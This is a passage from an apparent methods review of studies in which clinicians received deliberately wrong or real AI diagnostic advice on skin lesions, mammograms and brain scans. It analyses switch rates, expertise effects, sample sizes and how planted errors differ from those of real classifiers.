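One remedy is to match altered and unaltered cases on unaided accuracy, measured in a pilot. A better one is to rotate the wrong advice across the lesions. With 25 lesions in five sets of five, a fifth of the readers get wrong advice on the first set, another fifth on the second, and so on. Every lesion then appears with wrong advice for some readers and right advice for the rest, so differences in difficulty between lesions cancel out.

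### False conflict and false confirmation

The switch rate covers false conflict, in which wrong advice contradicts a clinician who is right. The 543 cases in the last row of the eight-way table are mostly false confirmations. A 2024 exchange in *Nature Communications* was about how much weight false conflict and false confirmation each deserve.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a study in which 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from nevi. They diagnosed the same lesions unaided, then with a model's diagnosis, then with its diagnosis and an explanation that pointed to dermoscopic features. The model's wrong diagnoses were its own errors, not ones the researchers introduced. The explanations increased clinicians' confidence and trust but did not, on average, make them more accurate.

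Rikard Rosenbacke and two colleagues responded with a letter arguing that research on AI advice had concentrated on clinicians who stubbornly reject correct advice, and had neglected false conflict and false confirmation. In his doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Rosenbacke reports that in their reanalysis, new errors from false conflict cancelled most of what clinicians gained by accepting correct advice, especially among the most experienced. He had also studied 11 physicians who made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, and traced over two thirds of all errors to false confirmation. He therefore objected to the proposal to use AI as a second opinion and skip further checks when it agrees with the doctor.

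Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their *Reply to* this letter, agreed that the neglected errors matter but argued that a list of errors is not enough. They added a fourth error, in which the clinician and AI are both right but the clinician changes to a wrong answer. They also added the four combinations that end in a right answer, which gives the same eight-way table as above. Their counts for 109 clinicians, with explanations, were as follows.

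| First answer and advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 795 | 58 |
| Clinician right, advice wrong (false conflict) | 82 | 64 |
| Clinician wrong, advice right | 199 | 160 |
| Both wrong (false confirmation) | 19 | 131 |

The reply is persuasive on the need for denominators. According to the letter, AI helped to "stamp out" the rejection of right advice among the weakest clinicians. Wies and colleagues note that these clinicians still rejected it in 52 of 104 cases (50%), compared with 160 of 359 (45%) for the whole group. But correcting the other 52 errors helped the weakest clinicians considerably, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 64%. Both sides therefore have a point, the reply about the rate and the letter about the total benefit.

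The counts support only a weaker version of Rosenbacke's main claim. Clinicians corrected 199 errors after right advice and lost 64 right answers to false conflict, so false conflict cancelled about a third of the gain. The loss exceeds half of the gain only if it also includes 58 right answers that clinicians abandoned even though the model agreed with them, and wrong advice can't have caused those changes.

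Clinicians dropped 58 of the right answers that the model supported, or 6.8%, whereas the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues dropped only 6 of 2,853, or 0.2%. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have been the cause. A simpler cause is the interval of at least two weeks between phases, since clinicians who diagnose a difficult lesion twice will sometimes give different answers. The same inconsistency must also inflate the switch rate in this data set, 44% (64 of 146), which is one reason not to compare that rate with the 14.4%.

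It also weakens a finding that both sides accept, that the best clinicians lose accuracy. The 15 whose accuracy exceeded the model's 80.4% made 26 errors unaided and 38 with advice and explanations. If the 15 were picked on their unaided answers, which covered only about 14 lesions each, some of them had been lucky and would have done worse on any second reading. They changed 20 right answers to wrong ones, and the model had supported the right answer in 8 of those cases.

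Wies and colleagues state that the clinicians' correctness was independent of the model's because the clinicians answered first, without advice. This is a mistake, because the errors can still be correlated if the same lesions are hard for both. Without advice, clinicians were right on 70% of the cases the model got right and on 49% of those it got wrong. The corresponding figures in the study by Küper and colleagues happen to be almost the same, 67% and 51%, although in that study the errors fell on hard lesions by chance.

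### How much harm does false confirmation do?

In the data from Küper and colleagues, 543 of the 1,876 wrong final answers (29%) came with wrong advice and a wrong first answer. Adding these to the 82, for a total of 625, would overstate the harm from wrong advice, because these dermatologists were wrong before they saw it and most would presumably have stayed wrong without it. They did lose a chance to be corrected. If the advice had been right in all 546 cases in which both it and the first answer were wrong, and dermatologists had accepted it at their usual rate of 10%, they would have corrected about 55 errors.

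That number is modest because these dermatologists seldom accepted advice. Clinicians who correct half their errors after right advice can lose many more corrections when the advice is wrong. Maron and colleagues found that dermatologists corrected 46% of their errors when the classifier was right and 1% when it made the same error.

When wrong advice reassures a clinician without changing their diagnosis, neither the switch rate nor a comparison of first and final answers can capture the harm. The harm occurs when the clinician doesn't arrange a second opinion or follow-up appointment that they would otherwise have arranged. To detect it, a study has to record confidence and management as well as diagnosis, and compare readers who see wrong advice with readers who see none.

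### Two possible answers or seven

How often false confirmation arises depends heavily on the number of possible answers. If the only choices are benign and malignant, there is only one wrong answer, so wrong advice agrees with every reader who is wrong. This happened in 49% of the altered cases in the study by Küper and colleagues (slightly less often if we leave out the undecided answers between 41 and 60). The average dermatologist saw five planted errors, but fewer than three of them contradicted a right answer.

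If the researchers instead draw the wrong advice at random from six wrong diagnoses, as in the Vienna experiment, it matches a particular reader's mistake with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%$$

whichever mistakes readers tend to make. Suppose that readers start out wrong on 36 of 100 altered images. The advice confirms the mistake about 6 times, and about 30 times it proposes a second wrong diagnosis.

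Those 30 cases do not fit the scheme that Rosenbacke and Wies and colleagues discuss, which assumes that two wrong answers agree, but they can matter to a patient. If a reader mistakes a basal cell carcinoma for a melanoma, her diagnosis is wrong but the lesion will still be removed. If the advice then persuades her that it is a nevus, she sends a patient with cancer home. An eight-way table records this as wrong before and wrong after, so a seven-class study also needs to count changes from any malignant diagnosis to any benign one.

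Plausible wrong advice can confirm more of the readers' mistakes. If half of the readers who are wrong have chosen the same look-alike as the researchers, the advice confirms 18 of 36 mistakes instead of 6. Two seven-class studies with the same number of planted errors can therefore differ threefold in how many mistakes the advice confirms.

### How precise is 14.4%?

Treating the 569 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 17.3%. The interval is too narrow because the same readers and lesions recur across cases.

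Repeated answers from one reader do limited damage here. Each dermatologist contributed 2.6 usable cases on average, so even with a correlation of 0.2 between one reader's answers, the correction from the section on preparing the advice widens the margin only from 2.9 to 3.3 points. Repeated answers on one lesion are a much bigger problem. If everyone had the same five altered lesions, each supplied about 114 of the 569 cases. An illustrative correlation of just 0.05 between answers on the same lesion multiplies the required sample by

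$$1 + (114 - 1) \times 0.05 \approx 6.7$$

The 569 cases then contain about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the margin grows to more than 7 points in each direction. Even an unlimited number of dermatologists reading the same five lesions would leave a margin of about 7 points, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the results would differ with another five lesions.

Researchers can allow for both kinds of repetition with a mixed model, in which every reader and every case has its own tendency:

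$$\log\frac{p_{rc}}{1 - p_{rc}} = \beta + u_r + v_c$$

Here $p_{rc}$ is the probability that reader $r$ abandons a right answer on case $c$, $\beta$ sets the overall level, $u_r$ is higher for readers who switch more readily, and $v_c$ is higher for lesions on which readers switch more readily. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a model of this form to predict whether people moved the slider. But five lesions are too few for any model to give a good estimate of the variation between lesions.

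The chest X-ray study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* shows how wide a properly calculated confidence interval can be. The researchers had the AI label eight normal X-rays as abnormal. Without AI, radiologists wrongly called these X-rays abnormal 51.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 82.3%). In one condition with the false labels, the rate rose to 86.0%. The increase was statistically significant (*P* = 0.01) because the researchers compared responses to the same eight X-rays. A few cases can therefore be enough to show that wrong advice does harm, but the size of the harm on other cases can still be very uncertain.

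Small denominators are an even bigger problem for individual readers. A dermatologist who was wrong on all five altered lesions has no switch rate, and if everyone had a 51% chance of being right on each lesion, about six of the 223 would have none. Averaging over readers leaves these dermatologists out and counts a reader with one usable case as much as a reader with five. Pooling the cases, as in 82 out of 569, gives more weight to readers who were often right. The choice probably matters little in this data set, because *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports a participant average of 85.1%, close to the pooled 85.6%.

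The noise in individual scores does affect attempts to explain them. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more right advice but kept fewer of their own right answers when the advice was wrong, which fits the Vienna researchers' idea that trust brings both benefit and vulnerability. They write that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance. Their test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, and the published percentages look like unsquared correlations (0.24 and 0.21). The average dermatologist's self-reliance score is based on fewer than three usable answers, so the true relationship could well be stronger than 4%, but this experiment can't show it.

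## Comparing novices with experts

Experience could protect clinicians from wrong advice. Experienced readers know more, so they can check the advice against what they see. They are also surer of their own answers, so they have less reason to change them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) sums up earlier research in which experts found relevant knowledge faster than novices and filtered out irrelevant information better, but still showed automation bias and overconfidence. In most experiments with wrong advice, the advice sways experienced readers less than novices, but it almost always affects them to some degree.

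### Five experience groups in Vienna

Tschandl and colleagues grouped readers by self-reported experience with dermoscopy. The table shows the group labels from their chart of the results with deliberately wrong AI advice, next to the questionnaire options they appear to match.

| Label in the chart | Option in the questionnaire | Readers with altered advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Less than 1 year | 63 |
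| Over 1 year | Opportunistic use for more than 1 year | 29 |
| Over 3 years | Regular use for 1 to 5 years | 29 |
| Over 5 years | Regular use for more than 5 years | 17 |
| Over 10 years | More than 10 years of experience | 14 |

The conclusion that faulty advice can mislead every group is based on this chart. The article's text does not give separate figures for the groups, and the article reports no test of whether they differed.

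The result for the most experienced group is too imprecise to show whether experts resisted the altered advice better than novices did. It comes from only 14 readers. Each batch had two altered images, so these readers made at least 28 judgements on them. If 80% of their first answers were right, about 22 of those judgements started from a correct diagnosis, and a switch rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

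### Equal losses can hide different switch rates

The Vienna chart also shows the change in accuracy, which depends on a group's initial accuracy. Suppose novices are right on 50 of 100 altered images and abandon 40% of those answers, while experts are right on 80 and abandon 25%. If nobody corrects an error, both groups lose 20 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the result if the experts' switch rate is slightly higher.

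| | Novices | Experts | Experts with a higher switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Switch rate | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Right answers abandoned | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Right at the end | 30 | 60 | 56 |

In the last column, the experts lose more accuracy than the novices, although they keep a larger share of their initially correct diagnoses and still finish with almost twice as many correct answers. A hospital needs the loss of accuracy to know how many extra errors a faulty classifier would cause. The switch rate better measures whether experience helps readers keep a correct diagnosis.

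The two measures agree when groups start out equally accurate. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, non-experts judging art and professionals judging skin lesions were both right about 51% of the time before they saw misleading advice. The non-experts' accuracy then fell by 17.2 percentage points and they abandoned about 33% of their right answers, compared with 7.1 points and 15% for the professionals. The two groups did different tasks, so the gap may not be due to expertise, and the paper treats it as descriptive only.

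### Experts changed fewer answers when the advice was unaltered

The earlier part of the Vienna project, with 302 readers and unaltered advice, has more detailed results by experience level. The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 30.7%), and experts changed 14.7% (9.9% to 19.6%).

These figures count every changed answer, including corrections, so they don't measure resistance to wrong advice. Experts probably also disagreed with the network less often than novices did, because experts and the network were both usually right. If both groups changed their answer in half of their disagreements, the figures would match disagreement on 52% of images for novices and 29% for experts.

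Another result avoids this problem because it includes only cases where the reader and the network disagreed. When the network's top diagnosis contradicted an expert's, experts switched in 29.8% of cases if they were confident (interval 14.1% to 45.4%) and in 53.9% if they were not (33.2% to 74.7%). The intervals are wide because this part of the project had only 15 experts. The least experienced readers tended to accept contradicting advice even when they were confident.

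Even confident experts gave way almost a third of the time. With the advice, experts' accuracy rose 13.4 points when they were unsure and fell 0.7 points when they were confident, so the confident experts' helpful and harmful changes must have roughly cancelled out. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the advice or not use it at all. That rule would also protect them from planted errors, provided they are right when they feel sure. The article doesn't break down the planted-error results by confidence, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work.

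Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than his or her own average. This measure may work better for experts than for novices. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), a study with 68 participants and 50 images, board-certified dermatologists were most accurate when they answered quickly, but residents were not. Some of the novice answers that Tschandl and colleagues counted as confident may therefore only have been quick.

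### Dermatologists and general practitioners

In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists with more years of practice trusted the AI less and relied on it less, whether it was right or wrong. Their lower trust slightly raised relative self-reliance, the share of right answers kept against wrong advice. The increase was about 0.001 per year of practice, which would add up to about 2 percentage points over twenty years. Trust accounted for only part of the link between experience and weight of advice, so the full effect of experience on self-reliance may be larger.

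Küper and colleagues also compared 62 dermatologists who had up to five years of experience with 161 who had more. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% in the early-career group and from 64.1% to 65.2% in the established group, and the gains did not differ significantly. This doesn't contradict the result on reliance, because more experienced dermatologists resisted both wrong advice, which raised their accuracy over all 24 lesions, and right advice, which lowered it, more often.

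Wrong advice can mislead experts and still mislead them slightly less often than other readers, so the result on self-reliance from Küper and colleagues doesn't have to contradict the Vienna experiment, although they write that it does. This fits an older study, *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), in which 52 dermatologists rated 25 lesion images and then saw a system's suggestions. They changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases in which the system disagreed, and those with more experience did so slightly but significantly less often. The 24% includes changes for the better, so it doesn't measure how often they switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

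Micocci and colleagues studied general practitioners, whose years in practice may not reflect their experience with skin. GPs who said they regularly used a dermatoscope were better at rejecting the wrong advice, both in their diagnoses (*P* = 0.005) and in their management plans (*P* = 0.023). GPs who were more confident in dermatology also did better, but the result for diagnosis was only just significant (*P* = 0.049). Age and training showed only non-significant trends.

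The link with dermatoscope use is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only five GPs counted as resilient in diagnosis and seven in management, on an index with the problems described earlier, and only two of the 50 used a dermatoscope weekly. The background questionnaire had 15 items. If the researchers tested all of them, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a *P* value below about 0.003, which none of these results reaches. The pictures were probably ordinary photographs, so dermatoscope use more likely reflects an interest in skin disease than a skill that helped directly. Only four GPs had practised for more than ten years, so the study provides little evidence about long experience.

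### Mammograms and aneurysms

Radiology has the clearest evidence that experience helps readers resist wrong advice but doesn't fully protect them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment described in the first section, in which the suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, gives the group sizes and reports that the very experienced radiologists averaged over 15 years of experience.

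| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time, which is very poor for specialists with that much practice but more than twice the rate of inexperienced radiologists. Based on the spread of individual scores, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 34% to 57% for the five very experienced readers and 10% to 29% for the inexperienced ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which radiologists took part.

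The experiment had no unaided readings, so we can't tell directly whether the experts resisted the advice or simply knew more. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion in a share $f$ of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise answers alone with accuracy $a$. Then

$$\text{correct with right advice} = f + (1-f)\,a, \qquad \text{correct with wrong advice} = (1-f)\,a$$

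and the difference between the two is $f$. On this model the inexperienced radiologists copied the suggestion 60% of the time and were right on 49% of the rest. The very experienced ones copied it 37% of the time and were right on 72% of the rest. Experience would then help in both ways, through less copying and through better judgement. The model assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that readers couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, so the percentages are only illustrative.

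When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists had a mean degree of bias of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has the most encouraging result for experts. Nine radiologists, three at each level, read the same 20 brain scans with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. The software had made real errors on ten of the scans, marking an aneurysm where there was none. When using the software, the radiologists looked at its marks before the original images. The table shows how often they rated the falsely marked vessel as certainly free of an aneurysm.

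| Experience | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The neuroradiologists' total didn't change, but there were only three of them, with 19 such ratings between them. Even if they had kept all 19, their true rate of giving in to wrong advice could be as high as about 15%.

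The kind of error may partly explain the contrast with the mammogram experiment. The false marks fell on vascular loops and other normal structures that resemble aneurysms, and specialists in brain vessels know these structures well. Some of the more experienced radiologists said that in practice they might recommend a follow-up scan to avoid legal trouble, even when they thought an aneurysm was unlikely. An expert who resists wrong advice in an experiment could therefore still act on it in a hospital.

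*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiographs, fits the general pattern. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants together.

Novices can gain a lot from AI advice when it is right. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Micocci and colleagues overlook this gain when they conclude that AI tools may suit clinicians with domain knowledge better than less expert ones. Experts can also be too resistant to advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the oesophagus that can lead to cancer, found that experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a wrong decision after a correct suggestion. Anyone deciding who should use a tool has to weigh these missed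 corrections against the correct decisions that clinicians abandon after wrong advice.

### What years of practice measure

Definitions of experience also differ between studies. The most experienced group in Vienna had used dermoscopy for more than ten years, while Küper and colleagues counted dermatologists as "established" after more than five years in dermatology. Their early-career group already worked in the field and was very different from the Vienna readers with less than a year of dermoscopy. A small difference between early-career and established dermatologists is therefore weak evidence about students or GPs.

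Years of practice are also a weak predictor of skill. Küper and colleagues found no significant correlation between experience and accuracy, with or without advice. The medical news site ReachMD reported a comparison of physicians and AI models in which physicians with less than three years of dermatology experience were right 68.2% of the time and those with more than ten years were right 74.2% of the time. With a gap of only six points, individual novices could often outperform individual experts.

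Tschandl and colleagues found a weak tendency for less experienced readers to gain more from unaltered advice (a correlation of −0.18). In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI help. Some became clearly more accurate with help and others less so, but years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited. Experience could still protect against wrong advice, because the study measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice. Experienced radiologists might resist both kinds more, and the two effects could then cancel out.

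Measuring skill directly and comparing strong readers with weak ones is sensible only if researchers use different cases to measure skill and the effect of the advice. A radiologist who happens to read a case badly will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more from AI, but the relationship between skill and gain was no longer significant when they used separate sets.

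*Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (Victor Rosenbacke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, divides dermatologists into quartiles by performance. Rosenbacke finds that high performers gained more when correct AI advice contradicted them but remained vulnerable when the AI was wrong. If he ranked them on the same lesions he used to measure the effect of the advice, lucky guesses could explain part of that vulnerability, as with the 15 best clinicians in the previous section. Ranking dermatologists with a short test on separate lesions avoids this problem. DermaChallenge, the Vienna platform, already had screening tests that could be used for this.

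### Confidence and case difficulty

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier work and identifies experts' sense of their own competence as the main reason they reject advice. Among the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, confidence rose with experience but accuracy did not. The more experienced dermatologists may therefore have resisted wrong advice partly because they were more confident, and not because they had better reasons.

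The slider exaggerates this effect. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it lay within 20 points of either end, and as right for a malignant lesion if it was above 60. Suppose two dermatologists rate a malignant lesion, and both move 30% of the way towards wrong advice at 20. One moves from 90 to 69, which is still right, while the other moves from 70 to 55, which counts as a switch. The confident dermatologist appears more resistant, even though both gave the advice the same weight.

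Case difficulty can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Experts get more of the hard images right, and readers at any level may be more likely to abandon a right answer on a hard image. In the following invented example, novices and experts both abandon 20% of their right answers on easy images and 60% on hard ones.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 50 easy images | 45 | 50 |
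| Right on 50 hard images | 5 | 30 |
| Abandoned on easy images | 9 | 10 |
| Abandoned on hard images | 3 | 18 |
| Overall switch rate | 12 of 50 (24%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |

The experts look more suggestible only because more of their correct answers were on hard images. A study can avoid this problem by comparing the groups image by image, or by giving wrong advice mainly on lesions that nearly all readers diagnose correctly unaided. The mixed model from the section on counting harm also helps if it includes a term for experience.

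Guessing can make novices look more easily misled than experts. If there are only two possible answers, a group that knows the answer for 30% of images and guesses on the rest will get about 65% right. More than half of those right answers are lucky guesses, compared with a quarter for a group that gets 80% right. Novices may give up lucky guesses easily, and researchers can distinguish these from firmly held diagnoses only if they ask readers how confident they are before showing the advice.

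### How many experts a firm comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two switch rates, $s_1$ for novices and $s_2$ for experts, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group must supply about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)\bigr]}{(s_1 - s_2)^2}$$

cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. The table assumes five planted errors per reader, first answers that are right 50% of the time for novices and 80% for experts, and a correlation of 0.2 between one reader's answers.

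| Switch rates, novices and experts | Usable cases per group if independent | Novices needed | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 25% | 149 | About 78 | About 60 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | About 151 | About 116 |
| 20% and 15% | 902 | About 469 | About 361 |

Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and adding novices only partly makes up for having too few experts. Even with an unlimited number of novices, detecting the difference between 40% and 25% would take about 26 experts, or about 20 if each saw ten planted errors instead of five. The Vienna experiment had 14 readers in its top group, the mammogram experiment five and the aneurysm study three. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review of radiology studies, notes that many had only one reader in one of their experience groups.

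Küper and colleagues had far more readers. If both groups were right on 51% of the altered lesions, the early-career dermatologists supplied about 158 usable cases and the established ones about 411. That would be enough to detect a difference in switch rates of about 9 percentage points. Allowing for repeated answers from the same reader, the difference would have to be larger to be detected.

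## Comparing planted errors with the errors of real classifiers

Most experiments with planted errors make about a fifth of the advice wrong. On difficult lesions, current classifiers are wrong about as often, but their errors fall on different lesions from the planted ones and usually come with less confidence.

### How often real classifiers are wrong

Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, compared three AI models with 652 physicians on dermatological cases that included rare and atypical lesions. The best model was the image-only version of PanDerm, which *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* had earlier tested on the Vienna platform. Choosing among nine diagnostic categories, it was wrong in 27.8% of cases, while an older convolutional network was wrong in 43.3%.

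Both rates are higher than the 21% that Küper and colleagues planted, but their dermatologists only had to separate benign from malignant lesions. On that task, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a specificity of 94%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so its sensitivity must have been about

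$$2 \times 0.82 - 0.94 = 0.70$$

PanDerm therefore missed about 30% of the malignant lesions and raised a false alarm on 6% of the benign ones. Its overall error rate in a study would depend on the share of lesions that were malignant. About 18% of its advice would be wrong if half were malignant, and about 8% if a tenth were.

Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled prospective studies that used dermoscopic images. AI systems working alone missed 19% of melanomas and raised false alarms on 24% of other lesions, so their overall error rate was between 19% and 24%, whatever the proportion of melanomas. This is the closest match to the planted error rates. But the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity from 63.6% to 94.5%. Most of the studies also used lesions that clinicians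 already suspected were melanoma, so the same systems would probably do better on ordinary moles.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher error rate for DERM, a Skin Analytics algorithm used in the British health service. The paper audits DERM's first three months at a hospital in north-west England. In 318 cases, a dermatologist saw the patient without any earlier human review of DERM's output, and the lesion was then biopsied. DERM's stated diagnosis matched the pathology report in 91 of these cases (28.6%), and the dermatologist's matched in 196 (61.6%).

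The 71% figure overstates how often a working system gives advice that is wrong in the sense that matters for planted errors. The audit counted "melanoma" as wrong if the lesion was an atypical mole. When Earnshaw and colleagues required only the right type of lesion, DERM's score rose to about 51%. DERM's classes also differ from the seven in Vienna, with separate outputs for squamous cell carcinoma, its earliest form and actinic keratosis, but only one for everything benign. The developers tuned DERM for sensitivity, so it may report melanoma for a lesion that is much more likely to be a mole. Earnshaw and colleagues give this as one reason for the low accuracy, along with poorer images than those used in training.

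The percentages reported for 353 biopsied lesions imply that DERM missed 7 of about 148 cancers and flagged 162 of the roughly 205 other lesions as cancer.

| Classifier | Question | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PanDerm, images only (Anriot and colleagues) | Which of nine diagnoses? | 28% of cases |
| Older network (Anriot and colleagues) | Which of nine diagnoses? | 43% of cases |
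| PanDerm, images only (Anriot and colleagues) | Benign or malignant? | About 30% of malignant lesions, 6% of benign ones |
| Several systems (Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues) | Melanoma or not? | 19% of melanomas, 24% of other lesions |
| DERM (Earnshaw and colleagues) | Exact diagnosis? | 71% of biopsied lesions |
| DERM (Earnshaw and colleagues) | Cancer or not? | 5% of cancers, 79% of other biopsied lesions |

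The DERM figures leave out lesions that nobody biopsied. Human reviewers discharged 231 of these after DERM had suggested a diagnosis, and DERM was presumably right about most of them. A dermatologist saw several hundred others and judged them not worth a biopsy, and DERM's output for these was probably often a false alarm. DERM's error rate over all referrals could therefore be higher or lower than its error rate on the biopsied lesions.

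### Look-alikes, blind spots and false alarms

Real classifiers make some errors more often than others, whereas a random planted error is equally likely to be any of the wrong diagnoses. The classifier in *DermaCalibra* (2026) recognised 1,036 of 1,177 basal cell carcinomas in an external test but only 46 of 82 squamous cell carcinomas, which it persistently confused with basal cell carcinoma. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of reviews, also cites a lower sensitivity for squamous cell carcinoma (60.3%) than for melanoma (84.2%) or basal cell carcinoma (83.7%).

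If one of these carcinomas is mistaken for the other, the patient is still diagnosed with cancer. Choosing a wrong diagnosis at random from the seven Vienna classes produces more serious errors, because four of the six wrong diagnoses for any malignant lesion are benign.

When a classifier's errors cluster, clinicians can also learn where to distrust it. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that many of the malignant lesions missed by both versions of PanDerm seemed to be at acral sites, such as the palms and soles. Anriot and colleagues suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas. A dermatologist who knew about these misses could distrust the program at these sites and trust it elsewhere. Randomly scattered errors have no such pattern, so an experiment that uses them can't show whether clinicians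 would find it.

Real classifiers also differ in whether they mostly raise false alarms or mostly miss cancers. On biopsied lesions, about 162 of DERM's 169 errors about cancer (96%) were false alarms. On an even mix of lesions, about five in six of PanDerm's errors would be missed cancers. Such a bias is often deliberate. *Multimodal classification of skin lesions based on lightweight gated low-rank hyper-fusion network* (2026) describes a classifier whose training and threshold both penalise missed cancers, so that it overestimates the risk of malignancy.

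An experiment that plants equal numbers of misses and false alarms matches neither program. Using DERM's mix of errors would be realistic, but with five planted errors per reader, only about one reader in five would be shown a cancer that the AI advice missed. The researcher would therefore learn very little about how readers respond to the most dangerous error.

A classifier's tendency to call lesions benign or malignant affects which changes of answer a study can observe. Maron and colleagues found that 72% of changed answers went from benign to malignant, and they suggest that dermatologists change their minds more readily in that direction. But the dermatologists had also missed many melanomas that the network caught. If the dermatologists and the network made their errors independently, the dermatologist would have said benign and the network malignant in about 60% of disagreements.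 The 95% confidence interval around the 72% runs from 53% to 91%, which includes 60%, so the dermatologists may have been equally willing to switch in either direction.

### Lesions that are hard for people too

Real classifiers tend to make errors on cases that clinicians also get wrong. In the study by Maron and colleagues, unaided dermatologists correctly classified 67% of the images the network got right and between 55% and 60% of those it got wrong.

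In *Impact of Large Language Model–assisted Differential Diagnosis on Clinical Decision-making in Dermatology*, Yamamura, Fujii and colleagues (2026) gave 23 junior residents 30 published cases, half of them tumours and half inflammatory diseases. For each case, the residents made a first diagnosis and then saw three suggestions from ChatGPT-5. In the 17 cases where the suggestions included the correct diagnosis, the residents' median accuracy rose from 64.7% to 82.4%. In the other 13, it fell from 15.4% to 7.7%, or from two correct answers to one.

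In the 13 cases where the advice was wrong, the typical resident had only two correct answers that the wrong advice could overturn. If the researchers had planted 13 errors on cases like the other 17, the same resident would have had eight or nine such answers. Planting errors on easier cases makes a study more efficient, but it also gives wrong advice more chances to do harm than it has in practice.

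The switch rate corrects for the number of right answers, but not for the possibility that people give up right answers more easily on hard cases. If natural errors fall on harder cases, they could therefore produce a higher switch rate than planted ones and still lead to the loss of fewer correct diagnoses overall. The residents' results fit this, since they lost a right answer in only one case in 13, but that was half of their right answers. The cases were not dermoscopic, and because the two readings came in a fixed order, some changes may have had nothing to do with the advice.

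### How sure the classifier looks when it is wrong

The planted errors in Vienna were shown with the same confidence as correct answers. In the invented melanoma example, the swap gave dermatofibroma 62.4% and melanoma 1.1%, whereas a natural error on a similar lesion might give nevus about 45% and melanoma about 38%. This difference probably matters, because Tschandl and colleagues found that readers switched more often when the gap between the probabilities was large. Küper and colleagues drew the position of the advice from the same range whether it was right or wrong, so their readers could not use confidence to spot errors either.

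With real networks, low confidence is often a warning that the answer may be wrong. Maron and colleagues calculated a confidence figure from the network's probability for its chosen class and showed it to dermatologists. The figure averaged 71.7% when the network was right and 34.8% when it was wrong.

Showing low confidence seems to have protected dermatologists from the network's errors less than one might expect. When the network wrongly contradicted a dermatologist, its mean confidence was 32.9%, and the dermatologists switched to its answer in 39% of cases. When it rightly contradicted them, its mean confidence was 65.4%, and they switched in 46%. Both switch rates are imprecise, so the true difference may be larger. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that readers dismiss an error because the percentage next to it is low.

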